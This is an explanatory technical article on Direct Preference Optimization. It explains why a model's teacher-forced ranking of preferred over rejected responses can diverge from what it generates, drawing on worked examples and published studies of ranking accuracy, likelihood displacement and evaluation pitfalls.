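# Why a language model trained to rank correct responses above incorrect ones may not generate them

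## How a language model scores a response and how it generates one

Preference training is a late stage in building a large language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better response in each pair, and adjust the model so that the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced a popular way of doing this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which developers still use. For instance, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the step after supervised fine-tuning for models of 8 and 32 billion parameters.

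A model trained this way may rank a pair of responses correctly and still not generate the better one when given the prompt. This can happen because ranking and generation use the same probabilities in different computations.

### Tokens and the product rule

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1.

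Most responses run to many tokens, so the probability of a whole response takes some multiplying. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response consisting of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of that response after that prompt. The product rule, which Xiao and Zhu (2025) set out in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots\pi(y_n\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}).$$

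Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. The final token marks the end of the response, so "Canberra" and "Canberra, of course" count as different responses.

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. A response of a hundred tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.00003, even though each token is very likely. Such small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The three-token response then has a log-probability of −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the hundred-token response has a log-probability of about −10.5 nats. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a gap of 2.3 nats between two responses means one is ten times as probable as the other.

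### Scoring a finished text

To compute the log-probability of "The capital is Canberra" after the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", software feeds the model the prompt and the entire response. At each position, the model outputs probabilities for the next token. The software adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each response token.

This procedure is called teacher forcing. The model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, even if it would have written something else. If it gives "The" a probability of only 0.001 as the first token, the total log-probability drops by 6.9 nats, but the next prediction still starts from "The". Training on a given text works the same way, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out that the input returns to the true token after each step, however wrong the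 model's prediction was.

### Writing a new one

In free generation, the model starts with only the prompt. The software chooses a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats these steps until it chooses the end marker. An early token can therefore affect the rest of the response. If the response opens with "Sydney", it cannot begin "The capital is", so the probability the model would have given "Canberra" after those words has no effect.

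In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) formally define scoring and generation and argue that people often conflate them. They also describe a standard worry that small errors add up during generation. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token gets through 200 tokens without an error only about 13% of the time. Exposure bias is the usual name for the mismatch between training on correct preceding text and generating from the model's own output.

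The response also depends on the rule for choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt always produces the same response, but that response may not be the most probable one overall. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and produces a response with probability at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, even though the most probable response beginning with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

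Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If the probabilities are not adjusted, sampling produces each response with exactly the probability given by the product rule, so a response with $\pi(y \mid x) = 0.01$ turns up about once in a hundred samples. In practice, people adjust the probabilities, and Xiao and Zhu describe the usual methods. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a temperature near zero amounts to greedy decoding. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p.

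A response's teacher-forced probability equals the frequency with which the model generates it under plain sampling. This links scoring to generation through the response's absolute probability, which a preference loss does not directly optimize.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does work on the absolute probability. Developers gather prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. For a prompt $x$ with a good response $y^+$ the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

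$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Only the tokens of the response count towards the loss; the prompt serves as context. The loss reaches zero only if the good response has a probability of 1, which leaves nothing for any other response. In real training it never gets there, but the direction is plain: a lower SFT loss on a response means that sampling produces the response more often.

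What SFT lacks is any example of a bad response. For that, developers turn to preference pairs.

### The DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues the model samples two responses after SFT and a person picks the better one, though many developers reuse public collections of pairs that came from other models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains on the pairs with this loss:

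$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y^+)-\hat r(y^-)\big),\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This is the loss for one pair, and training averages it over all of them. The symbols are these:

- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that usually dates from the end of SFT. It serves as the baseline and never changes.
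- $\beta$ (beta) is a positive number that the developer sets. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives 0.1 for a recent model, which its developers trained on over 100,000 pairs.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The quantity $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, which is beta times the change in its log-probability from the reference model to the trained one. The reward margin is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's. When training starts from the reference model, the margin is initially 0, so $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. A larger margin always gives a lower loss.

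The word "reward" is a trace of where the formula comes from. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on human judgements, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's output, with a penalty, weighted by beta, for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem. For a reward $r$, the ideal model is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

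where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every response the model could write. But the standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ at $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the subtraction.

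This cancellation reduces the compute DPO needs, but it also removes the only term that involved responses outside the pair. If training halves the probabilities of both $y^+$ and $y^-$, the loss does not change.

In this loss, beta sets how far the model has to move to reach a given margin. With beta at 0.1, raising the probability ratio between the two responses by a factor of 100 gives a margin of 0.46. With beta at 0.5, the same change gives 2.3, which lowers the loss to about 0.1. Training on the loss involves no free generation. The software uses teacher forcing to score two given texts under two models, then updates one of the models.

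### Three possible answers

A small example shows how far ranking and generation can diverge. The prompt is again "What is the capital of Australia?" Suppose the only possible answers are "Canberra", "Melbourne" and "Sydney", each a single token. The training data contain one pair, with "Canberra" as the preferred response and "Melbourne" as the rejected one. "Sydney" does not appear in the training data. Beta is 0.1.

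| Answer | Probability, reference model | Probability, trained model | Change in log-probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (preferred) | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.23 |
| Melbourne (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.0001 | −6.91 | −0.69 |
| Sydney (in no pair) | 0.80 | 0.9899 | +0.21 | +0.02 |

The reward margin rises from 0 to −0.23 − (−0.69) = 0.46, and the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(0.46)$, falls from 0.693 to about 0.49. The two answers started out equally probable, and "Canberra" is now a hundred times as probable as "Melbourne". The pair counts as a success for both reward accuracy, which depends on the sign of the margin, and ranking accuracy, which compares the trained model's own probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*.

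After training, sampling produces the correct answer, "Canberra", one time in a hundred, down from one in ten. Greedy decoding still answers "Sydney" every time. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 also never produces "Canberra", because the probability of "Sydney" alone reaches the threshold. Tracking the SFT loss on "Canberra" would have revealed the problem immediately, since it rises from 2.30 to 4.61 while the DPO loss falls.

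A second trained model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.009 to "Melbourne" and 0.091 to "Sydney". The ratio of preferred to rejected is again 100 to 1, so the margin is again 0.46. The DPO loss is therefore also the same, 0.49, even though this model gives the right answer 90% of the time and the first model gives it 1% of the time.

Similar examples date from at least 2024. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a reference model that splits its probability evenly between a preferred and a rejected response and gives a third response none. A model that gives the preferred response 0.1, the rejected one 0 and the third 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. Reinforcement learning with the penalty described above could not produce this model, because the ideal model for that problem gives zero probability to any response the reference model gives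 zero. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three responses and compares the DPO and SFT losses. With 0.2 on the preferred response and 0.8 on the third, the DPO loss is zero, but the SFT loss reaches zero only when the preferred response has all the probability. Both papers assume a perfectly minimised loss, whereas the Canberra example works with a loss of 0.49, which is still far from zero.

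These examples show what the loss permits, but there is some reason to expect that training wouldn't produce those outcomes, since each DPO update pushes towards a higher log-probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the rejected response. If training could adjust the scores of the three answers independently, gradient descent (the usual method, which reduces the loss in small steps) would raise the probability of "Canberra" from this starting point. In a real network, however, the responses share parameters, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of another. Preferred responses often do become less probable during training, an effect that *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement.

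*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that relative ranking can suffice for tasks like creative writing, where a response only needs to be better than another, but not for reasoning problems with right and wrong answers. In the paper's DPO runs, the implicit reward of the preferred responses stopped growing in the later stages of training, while that of the rejected responses dropped sharply.

DPO improves what some models write and hardly improves what others write, even when they train on the same kind of data. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compares DPO with SFT for small models that learn from a stronger model's solutions, and measures the result by free generation on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. DPO matched or beat SFT for most of the small models. It did worse than SFT for the models that gave the correct solutions the lowest log-probability before training, and one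 of these, Gemma-2-2B, stayed close to its original accuracy.

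## Measuring ranking and free generation on the same model

DPO training software usually logs the loss and the reward accuracy, both of which are computed with teacher forcing. Testing what the model writes on its own takes longer and requires a way to judge the output. To compare ranking with generation, a developer needs to measure both on the same prompts, first for the reference model before training and then for several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Some of the prompts should come from outside the training data, since a model can memorise its training pairs.

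### What to measure

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin. It is uninformative before training, when every margin is zero. After training, a reward accuracy of 90% means that in 90% of the pairs the preferred response became more probable relative to the rejected one, regardless of their starting probabilities. A pair counts as a success even if the rejected response was a million times as probable as the preferred one before training and is still a thousand times as probable afterwards.

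Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Chen and colleagues consider it the more practical of the two accuracies because people sample from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference model. It can also be measured before training, so a developer can see whether training changed it.

Ranking responses by log-probability favours short ones. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, so a long good answer can easily rank below a short bad one. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens corrects for this, and Chen and colleagues report both versions. But they point out that nobody has a clear way to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so the corrected version is less closely tied to what the model will write.

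The absolute log-probability of the preferred response shows whether that response became more or less likely, which neither accuracy shows. The total over all tokens measures how likely the model is to generate that exact text. The average per token makes texts of different lengths comparable, but it can hide a very unlikely token. For example, a response of 100 tokens with a total of −10 nats averages −0.1 per token. Every token might have a probability of about 0.9, or 99 tokens might be almost certain and one might have a probability of about 0.00005. In the second case, the model will almost never produce that token on its own. The lowest token probability distinguishes the two cases, so it is worth checking as well.

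Even the total covers only a single text, while a developer normally wants any response that shows the preferred behaviour. Suppose a dismissive reply has a probability of 0.01 and a billion different helpful replies have a probability of $10^{-10}$ each. The dismissive reply ranks above every helpful reply because it is 100 million times as probable as any one of them. Yet the helpful replies together make up 10% of samples, ten times the share of the dismissive reply.

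Only free generation measures how often the behaviour appears. Greedy decoding takes little compute and shows the model's default behaviour. However, a token's probability can rise substantially without the token becoming the most likely one, in which case the greedy output stays the same. Sampling several responses per prompt detects such changes if there are enough samples. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses is absent from a set of 20 samples about 82% of the time. The temperature and top-p settings should match those the model will use later.

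When a prompt has no single right answer, developers use the win rate, which is how often a person or another model prefers the trained model's response to that of a comparison model, often the reference model. Human judgements are expensive, and model judges have their own biases. A win rate above 50% also does not show why the judge preferred the responses, so it does not prove that the trained model now generates the behaviour favoured in the preference pairs.

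The first trained model from the Canberra example shows how these measures can give different results for the same prompt. To calculate the win rate, we assume a judge who always prefers the right answer, and we count a tie as half a win.

| Measure | Reference model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | undefined | 100% |
| Ranking accuracy | 100% (a tie) | 100% |
| Log-probability of "Canberra" | −2.30 | −4.61 |
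| Correct under greedy decoding | 0% | 0% |
| Correct under plain sampling | 10% | 1% |
| Win rate against the reference model | 50% | 45.5% |

### Ranking accuracy in released models

The study that established ranking accuracy as a way of examining preference training, by Chen and colleagues, tested the expectation that a preference-trained model will rank pairs of responses well, whatever it writes. They compared the probabilities that more than a dozen open models gave to the preferred and rejected responses, using up to 1,000 examples from each of several public preference datasets.

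The four models with preference training were Llama 2 7B Chat, Tulu 2 7B DPO, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT. On most datasets their ranking accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the test pairs of HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers compared two replies from an assistant, they scored 51% to 53% with length normalisation and 46% to 47% without it. Normalisation made a larger difference on test pairs from Reddit discussions, where they scored 43% to 45% with it and 23% to 24% without it.

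One dataset, a synthetic collection called Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, was much easier. Zephyr 7B DPO reached 95% accuracy on it with length normalisation, but the same model had reached 94% before DPO, and Mistral 7B, which had no preference training, also reached about 94%. So there is little sign that preference training produced the good ranking. On the HH-RLHF test pairs, DPO changed Zephyr's accuracy from 49.5% to 50.9% and Tulu 2's from 51.8% to 51.4%.

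When Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train several models on the preferred responses, ranking accuracy did not rise significantly either. They do not find this surprising, because supervised fine-tuning never uses the rejected responses.

Perhaps 100% is the wrong standard, though. People disagree about many pairs, and DPO deliberately keeps the model close to the reference model. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect training would produce. The ideal model for a reward $r$ multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and a constant, so the ratio of two responses depends on the difference between their rewards. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y^+$, the Bradley–Terry model gives $e^{r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)}=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Putting the two together gives

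$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The ideal model ranks the pair correctly if this ratio is above 1. If three of four raters prefer $y^+$, then $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is 3. With beta at 0.1, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, so the ideal model ranks the pair correctly even if the reference model favours the wrong response by up to 11 nats. With beta at 1, the limit is only 1.1 nats.

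This calculation needs the votes of individual raters, which few datasets contain. Chen and colleagues used a validation set from AlpacaFarm with four raters per pair, and tried values of beta from 0.01 to 10 because they did not know the value for every model. Without length normalisation, the four models had a median ideal accuracy of 93% to 99% and a real accuracy of 40% to 42%. With normalisation, the ideal accuracy was 73% to 98% and the real accuracy was 53% or 54%. Across both versions, real accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below the ideal.

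The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ideal accuracy assumes perfect training on exactly these pairs. The developers of many released models have not documented their training data, so a poor score may partly reflect pairs the model was not trained on.

That objection does not apply to the models that Chen and colleagues trained themselves. They ran DPO on HH-RLHF with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each, and checked the rankings on a sample of 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell and the reward margins grew steadily. But in the Pythia run, at the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the margin came from pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only far beyond that point, when the model was overfitting.

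### How far the loss must fall to correct a ranking

The DPO loss can fall without changing the ranking because it measures improvement relative to the reference model. Chen et al.'s Theorem 4.1 gives the exact loss at which a wrong ranking becomes correct, and it takes only a few lines to derive.

Let $c$ be the reference model's lead for the rejected response and $d$ the trained model's lead for the preferred response, both in nats:

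$$c=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)},\qquad d=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Rearranging the terms inside the DPO loss turns it into

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(d+c)\big).$$

The ranking is correct if $d\ge 0$, which is the same as $\beta(d+c)\ge\beta c$. Since $-\log\sigma$ always falls as its input rises, that condition is in turn the same as

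$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

So the model ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss on that pair is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 nats. Before training, the loss is 0.693, as it is for every pair. If training lowers the loss to 0.3, the reward margin is about 1.05. This is positive, so the pair counts towards reward accuracy. Dividing the margin by beta gives $d+c=10.5$, and since $c=20$, $d=-9.5$. The trained model therefore still assigns the rejected response about 13,000 times the probability of the preferred one. The loss has to fall below $-\log\sigma(2)$, or about 0.127, to correct the ranking.

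The threshold drops quickly as the reference model's error grows:

| Reference model's lead for the rejected response | Loss needed for a correct ranking (beta = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 |
| 5 nats | 0.474 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 |
| 20 nats | 0.127 |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 |
| 100 nats | 0.000045 |

A smaller beta makes the threshold look easier to meet. With beta at 0.01 and the same 20 nats, a loss of 0.598 is enough, but the model still has to shift the log-probability gap by 20 nats. Two runs with different values of beta can therefore have the same loss and very different rankings.

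Leads of 20 nats are not unusual for long texts. Several of the training pairs that Chen and colleagues list as hard for Pythia 2.8B to learn have leads above 400 nats. In one of them, a user who has asked about VPN services says they will check a review site. The preferred response is a long paragraph on how to compare services, and the rejected response is "You're welcome." The reference model favours the short reply by 457.6 nats. At beta = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to around $10^{-20}$ to reverse the order. It averaged 3.05 over three runs at the best checkpoint, above the starting value of 0.693, so on average training had widened the short reply's lead. The pairs they list as easy to flip have leads of only 0.26 to 0.45 nats.

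The VPN ranking may not need correcting. A model that writes long, helpful paragraphs most of the time would still give any particular one a lower total probability than a two-word reply. Low ranking accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about generation when the two responses differ a lot in length than when they are similar in length or are short answers that are simply right or wrong.

### Ranking, loss and win rate during training

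Ranking accuracy and output quality might move together even if the accuracy is low. Chen and colleagues tracked both while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO for one epoch (one pass through the training data). At each checkpoint, the model answered 500 training prompts, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the reference model.

While the model's parameters were still close to the reference model's, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling, so the usual check for overfitting would not have caught this decline.

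They also varied the reference model's influence directly, by multiplying its lead $c$ in the loss by a factor $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\gamma=0$ removes the reference model. They trained models with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. When the reference model had a strong influence, at $\gamma$ of 1.25 and above, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. With weaker influence, the models moved further from their starting point and this relationship no longer held.

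Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margin too far damages the model's ability to write, which it mostly acquired before preference training. Their experiment cannot confirm this. It covers one model on one dataset, and ranking and writing quality both change with the amount of training, so even their early agreement does not show that better ranking caused better writing. In 2024, Tang and colleagues also examined the difference between classifying pairs and generating responses when they compared training with and without the model's own samples.

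In a wider set of runs, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found even less of a connection between reward accuracy and the quality of generated text. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of beta and three losses: DPO, IPO (which pulls the log-probability gap towards a fixed target) and SLiC (which stops pushing once the gap is large enough). They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with ones written by people.

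For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both classified pairs better and wrote better summaries. The correlation disappeared among IPO models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rate no better than reward accuracy did. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest reward accuracy or the lowest loss is therefore not selecting for output quality.

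With a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse. An evaluation at the end of training would have missed the peak, which is a good reason to generate from intermediate checkpoints, even on a small set of prompts.

### When a higher likelihood does not help

The absolute log-probability of the preferred response is directly linked to sampling, but Rafailov and colleagues explain why some decline in it is normal. Developers often run SFT on the preferred responses first, so the reference model roughly matches their distribution. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over texts from the reference model is the negative of a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is never below zero. If the match were exact,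 the average log-probability of preferred responses could therefore only stay the same or fall as the model moved away from the reference model.

In the summarisation runs, the win rate initially improved as the preferred responses became less probable, and it fell only after their probability had dropped further. A falling log-probability therefore does not prove that training has failed, but it becomes worrying when success in free generation falls too.

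In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) studied the same question on larger models, the 7B and 35B versions of Cohere's Command R. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC, using a public dataset of 62,600 pairs and a private one of over 100,000. For each loss, they tried six settings of its main parameter. The models then answered 433 varied prompts at temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.75.

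The evaluation used win probabilities instead of counting wins. A reward model scored each answer and a competitor's answer, and the logistic function of the difference gave the win probability, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal. The competitors included GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o.

Neither a higher likelihood for the preferred responses nor a wider gap to the rejected ones reliably raised the win probability. The best checkpoints mostly lay in the middle of the range. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the plot of win probability against the preferred responses' log-likelihood better than a straight line, with an error about 24% lower for the 7B model and 26% lower for the 35B model. Very large gaps coincided with a falling win probability, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 training steps. Shi and colleagues also checked whether output length could explain the likelihood differences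 and found no significant correlation.

Shi and colleagues then added a supervised term, the SFT loss on the preferred response multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. They combined four weights with three values of beta in DPO. When the term hardly changed the likelihood, it hardly changed the win probability either, and when it raised the likelihood, it did not always raise the win probability. Runs with similar final likelihoods behaved much alike, whatever their settings. They conclude that the term is a way to control likelihood, and that a developer can still push the likelihood too high with it.

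On two datasets of short factual questions, however, models that assigned a higher likelihood to preferred responses gave better answers under greedy decoding. The F1 score used to grade them measures word overlap with a reference answer and favours brevity. Asked where Dakar is, one model answered "Senegal" and scored 100%, while another gave a correct full sentence and scored 8.7%. But when GPT-4o judged correctness instead, the scores rose overall and the trend remained. So a high likelihood may suit a model that has to recall facts but be too high for an assistant that answers open-ended requests.

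To tell when a falling likelihood has gone too far, Shi and colleagues recommend watching the ten most probable next tokens. One warning sign is that their entropy rises at first and then drops. Entropy is highest when the ten tokens are equally probable and zero when one of them has all the probability.

A choice between two tokens shows why the reversal matters. Suppose the probability of the token from the preferred response falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. Its log-probability falls throughout, but the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit and then returns to 0.47, because the model now favors the other token as strongly as it first favored this one. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy and win probability often turned down at the same point.

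Their other warning sign is a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens. In the hinge-loss runs on the public dataset, entropy kept rising and never reversed, but probability kept moving to tokens outside the top ten. The output became more random, and a model in that state can start mixing languages. The sign did not appear in the runs on the private dataset, where the total probability held steady.

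Both signs are easy to track and could be used to trigger early stopping, but they are indirect. In these experiments, a reward model rather than people judged the answers, and some tasks, such as picking a random number, need a spread-out distribution.

### Answers that do not stop

*From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (Wang, 2026) shows how completely likelihood and generation can diverge, and how a more detailed measurement can locate the problem. Wang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, on short answers to medical questions from the SLAKE dataset. The training was plain SFT with no preference loss, so DPO did not cause the problem. A typical question asks which kind of scan produced an image, and the answer is "MRI".

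Training reduced the loss per token on the correct answers, measured under teacher forcing, from 4.37 to 0.38 on 4,918 training questions. The loss also fell from 4.32 to 0.48 on 1,053 validation questions, so the model had not just memorised the training answers. But the share of freely generated answers that matched the correct answer fell from 56.57% to 2.34% on the same training questions.

The outputs explain most of the difference. After training, the model wrote a comma-separated list for 97.25% of the questions, and only 2.44% of the outputs contained an end marker. The first item on the list was exactly right in 71.88% of cases, better than the original model's score. The model had apparently learned to give the answer but failed to stop afterward.

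Wang also measured the loss on the end marker alone, which rose from 0.011 to 6.56, equivalent to a fall in probability from about 99% to about 0.14%. The training examples had left out the end marker, which probably contributed to the failure, but Wang did not establish that this omission caused it.

Including the end marker in the response's log-probability, as the product rule requires, might not have revealed the problem. For a one-token answer, the average losses on the answer token and the end marker add up to 4.38 before training and 6.94 after, which is worse. For a two-token answer, the total falls from 8.75 to 7.31, so the complete response looks better even though the model rarely finishes it. The end marker's loss therefore needs to be reported separately.

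Before training, the model got more than half the answers right, even though its loss of 4.37 nats per token corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1.3%. A few answers with extremely low probabilities can dominate the average loss, and a difference in capitalisation can make a text improbable without making the answer wrong. The median over questions, or a histogram, would show the typical case better.

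Scoring can give misleading results when it splits the text into different tokens than the model does when generating. In a separate set of experiments in the same work, the model had to answer multiple-choice questions by writing a letter between tags. Wang first scored the four letters with teacher forcing, treating the closing bracket of the opening tag and the letter as two tokens. When the model generated freely, it produced them as a single token. The two versions look identical on screen, but the model assigns them separate probabilities. On 1,500 validation questions, the highest-scoring letter differed from the letter the model wrote 60.4% of the time.

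An apparent gain from one of the training methods disappeared once the scores came from the tokens the model actually used. So it helps to save the token IDs from generation and check that the scoring software uses the same ones before concluding that ranking and generation disagree.

### Choosing a reply and writing one

Many evaluations show a model several replies and ask it to pick the best, which is a different procedure from ranking replies by likelihood. In a likelihood ranking, the software scores each reply separately, without showing the model the others. In a selection task, the prompt contains all the replies, and the model writes a letter such as "B". The probability of that letter is not the probability of the reply it stands for, so a model can pick a reply that it would almost never write, and a long reply is at no direct disadvantage.

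*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compared selection with free generation on eight recent models. The benchmark uses "preference" differently, to mean a user's lasting taste that the assistant has in its memory. Each of the 1,227 test items combines such a taste and a request with two situations, one where the assistant should follow the taste and one where it should set it aside.

In one item, the user wants advice on what to order at a market hall, and the assistant's memory shows that this person drinks no coffee except single-origin, poured by hand. In the first situation, the user has enough credit for anything on the menu. In the second, the credit covers only coffee from a self-serve urn. When Claude Opus 5 chose among four replies, it correctly picked the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and ordinary drip coffee in the second. But when it wrote its own answer for the second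 situation, it began "Skip the urn" and suggested walking to another shop.

The model succeeds at selection on an item if it chooses a suitable reply in both situations. It succeeds at free generation if another model judges that it used the taste only in the right situation and gave a workable answer in both. The last column of the table gives the share of items for which the model's own answers followed the taste in both situations, counting only items on which it selected correctly.

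| Model | Success in selection | Success in free generation | Followed the taste in both written answers after correct selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 85.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
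| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 90.1% |

Lu and colleagues warn against comparing the two success rates directly, because the scoring rules differ and the generation figures leave out answers that hedge between options. The last column is more convincing because it tracks the same model on the same items. Its scores still depend on the judge, though, and humans checked the test materials but not the generated answers.

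The options themselves may be part of the explanation. A list of replies shows the model that it can set the user's taste aside, while in free generation it has to come up with that alternative itself. Lu and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it. They found that the options and the situation carry a good deal of information on their own. With the user's taste removed from the prompt, the five models they tested still picked the reply matching that taste 30% to 40% of the time where it was suitable, and only 2% to 3% where it was not.

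A stricter instruction that distinguished between whether a taste was real and whether it was relevant helped some models. GPT-6 Astra's success in free generation rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, while Kimi K3's fell slightly. Lu and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training, so their results do not isolate its effect. They also did not measure likelihood rankings. A good score on a selection test cannot replace a likelihood ranking or a generation test.

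Scores for free generation need checking too, because a strict scoring rule can make a model look worse than it is. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,320 planning tasks in which the right response was to act, to ask a question or to propose a change to the constraints. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.57% of the time, but only 50.79% of its responses passed every check on their content.

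On the 720 tasks that called for a change to the constraints, the model always made the right choice but always failed the full check. Each response left a required field missing or empty, and the prompt was inconsistent about what should go there. When Li and colleagues spelled out the required content in a follow-up test, most of the gap between choosing correctly and answering correctly disappeared. Answer scoring also affected the results of a 2026 study on financial filings. Reading a sample of the failed outputs is the quickest way to find out whether the model lacks the preferred behaviour or the scoring program failed to recognise it.

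## Finding where the probability goes when preferred responses become less likely

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" when the preference loss has fallen but the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset is lower than before training. They also use it for single pairs. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so any probability the preferred response loses goes to other responses. This does no harm if those responses are just as good, but if they are worse, the model can rank its training pairs correctly and still get worse at the task.

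### How both log-probabilities can fall

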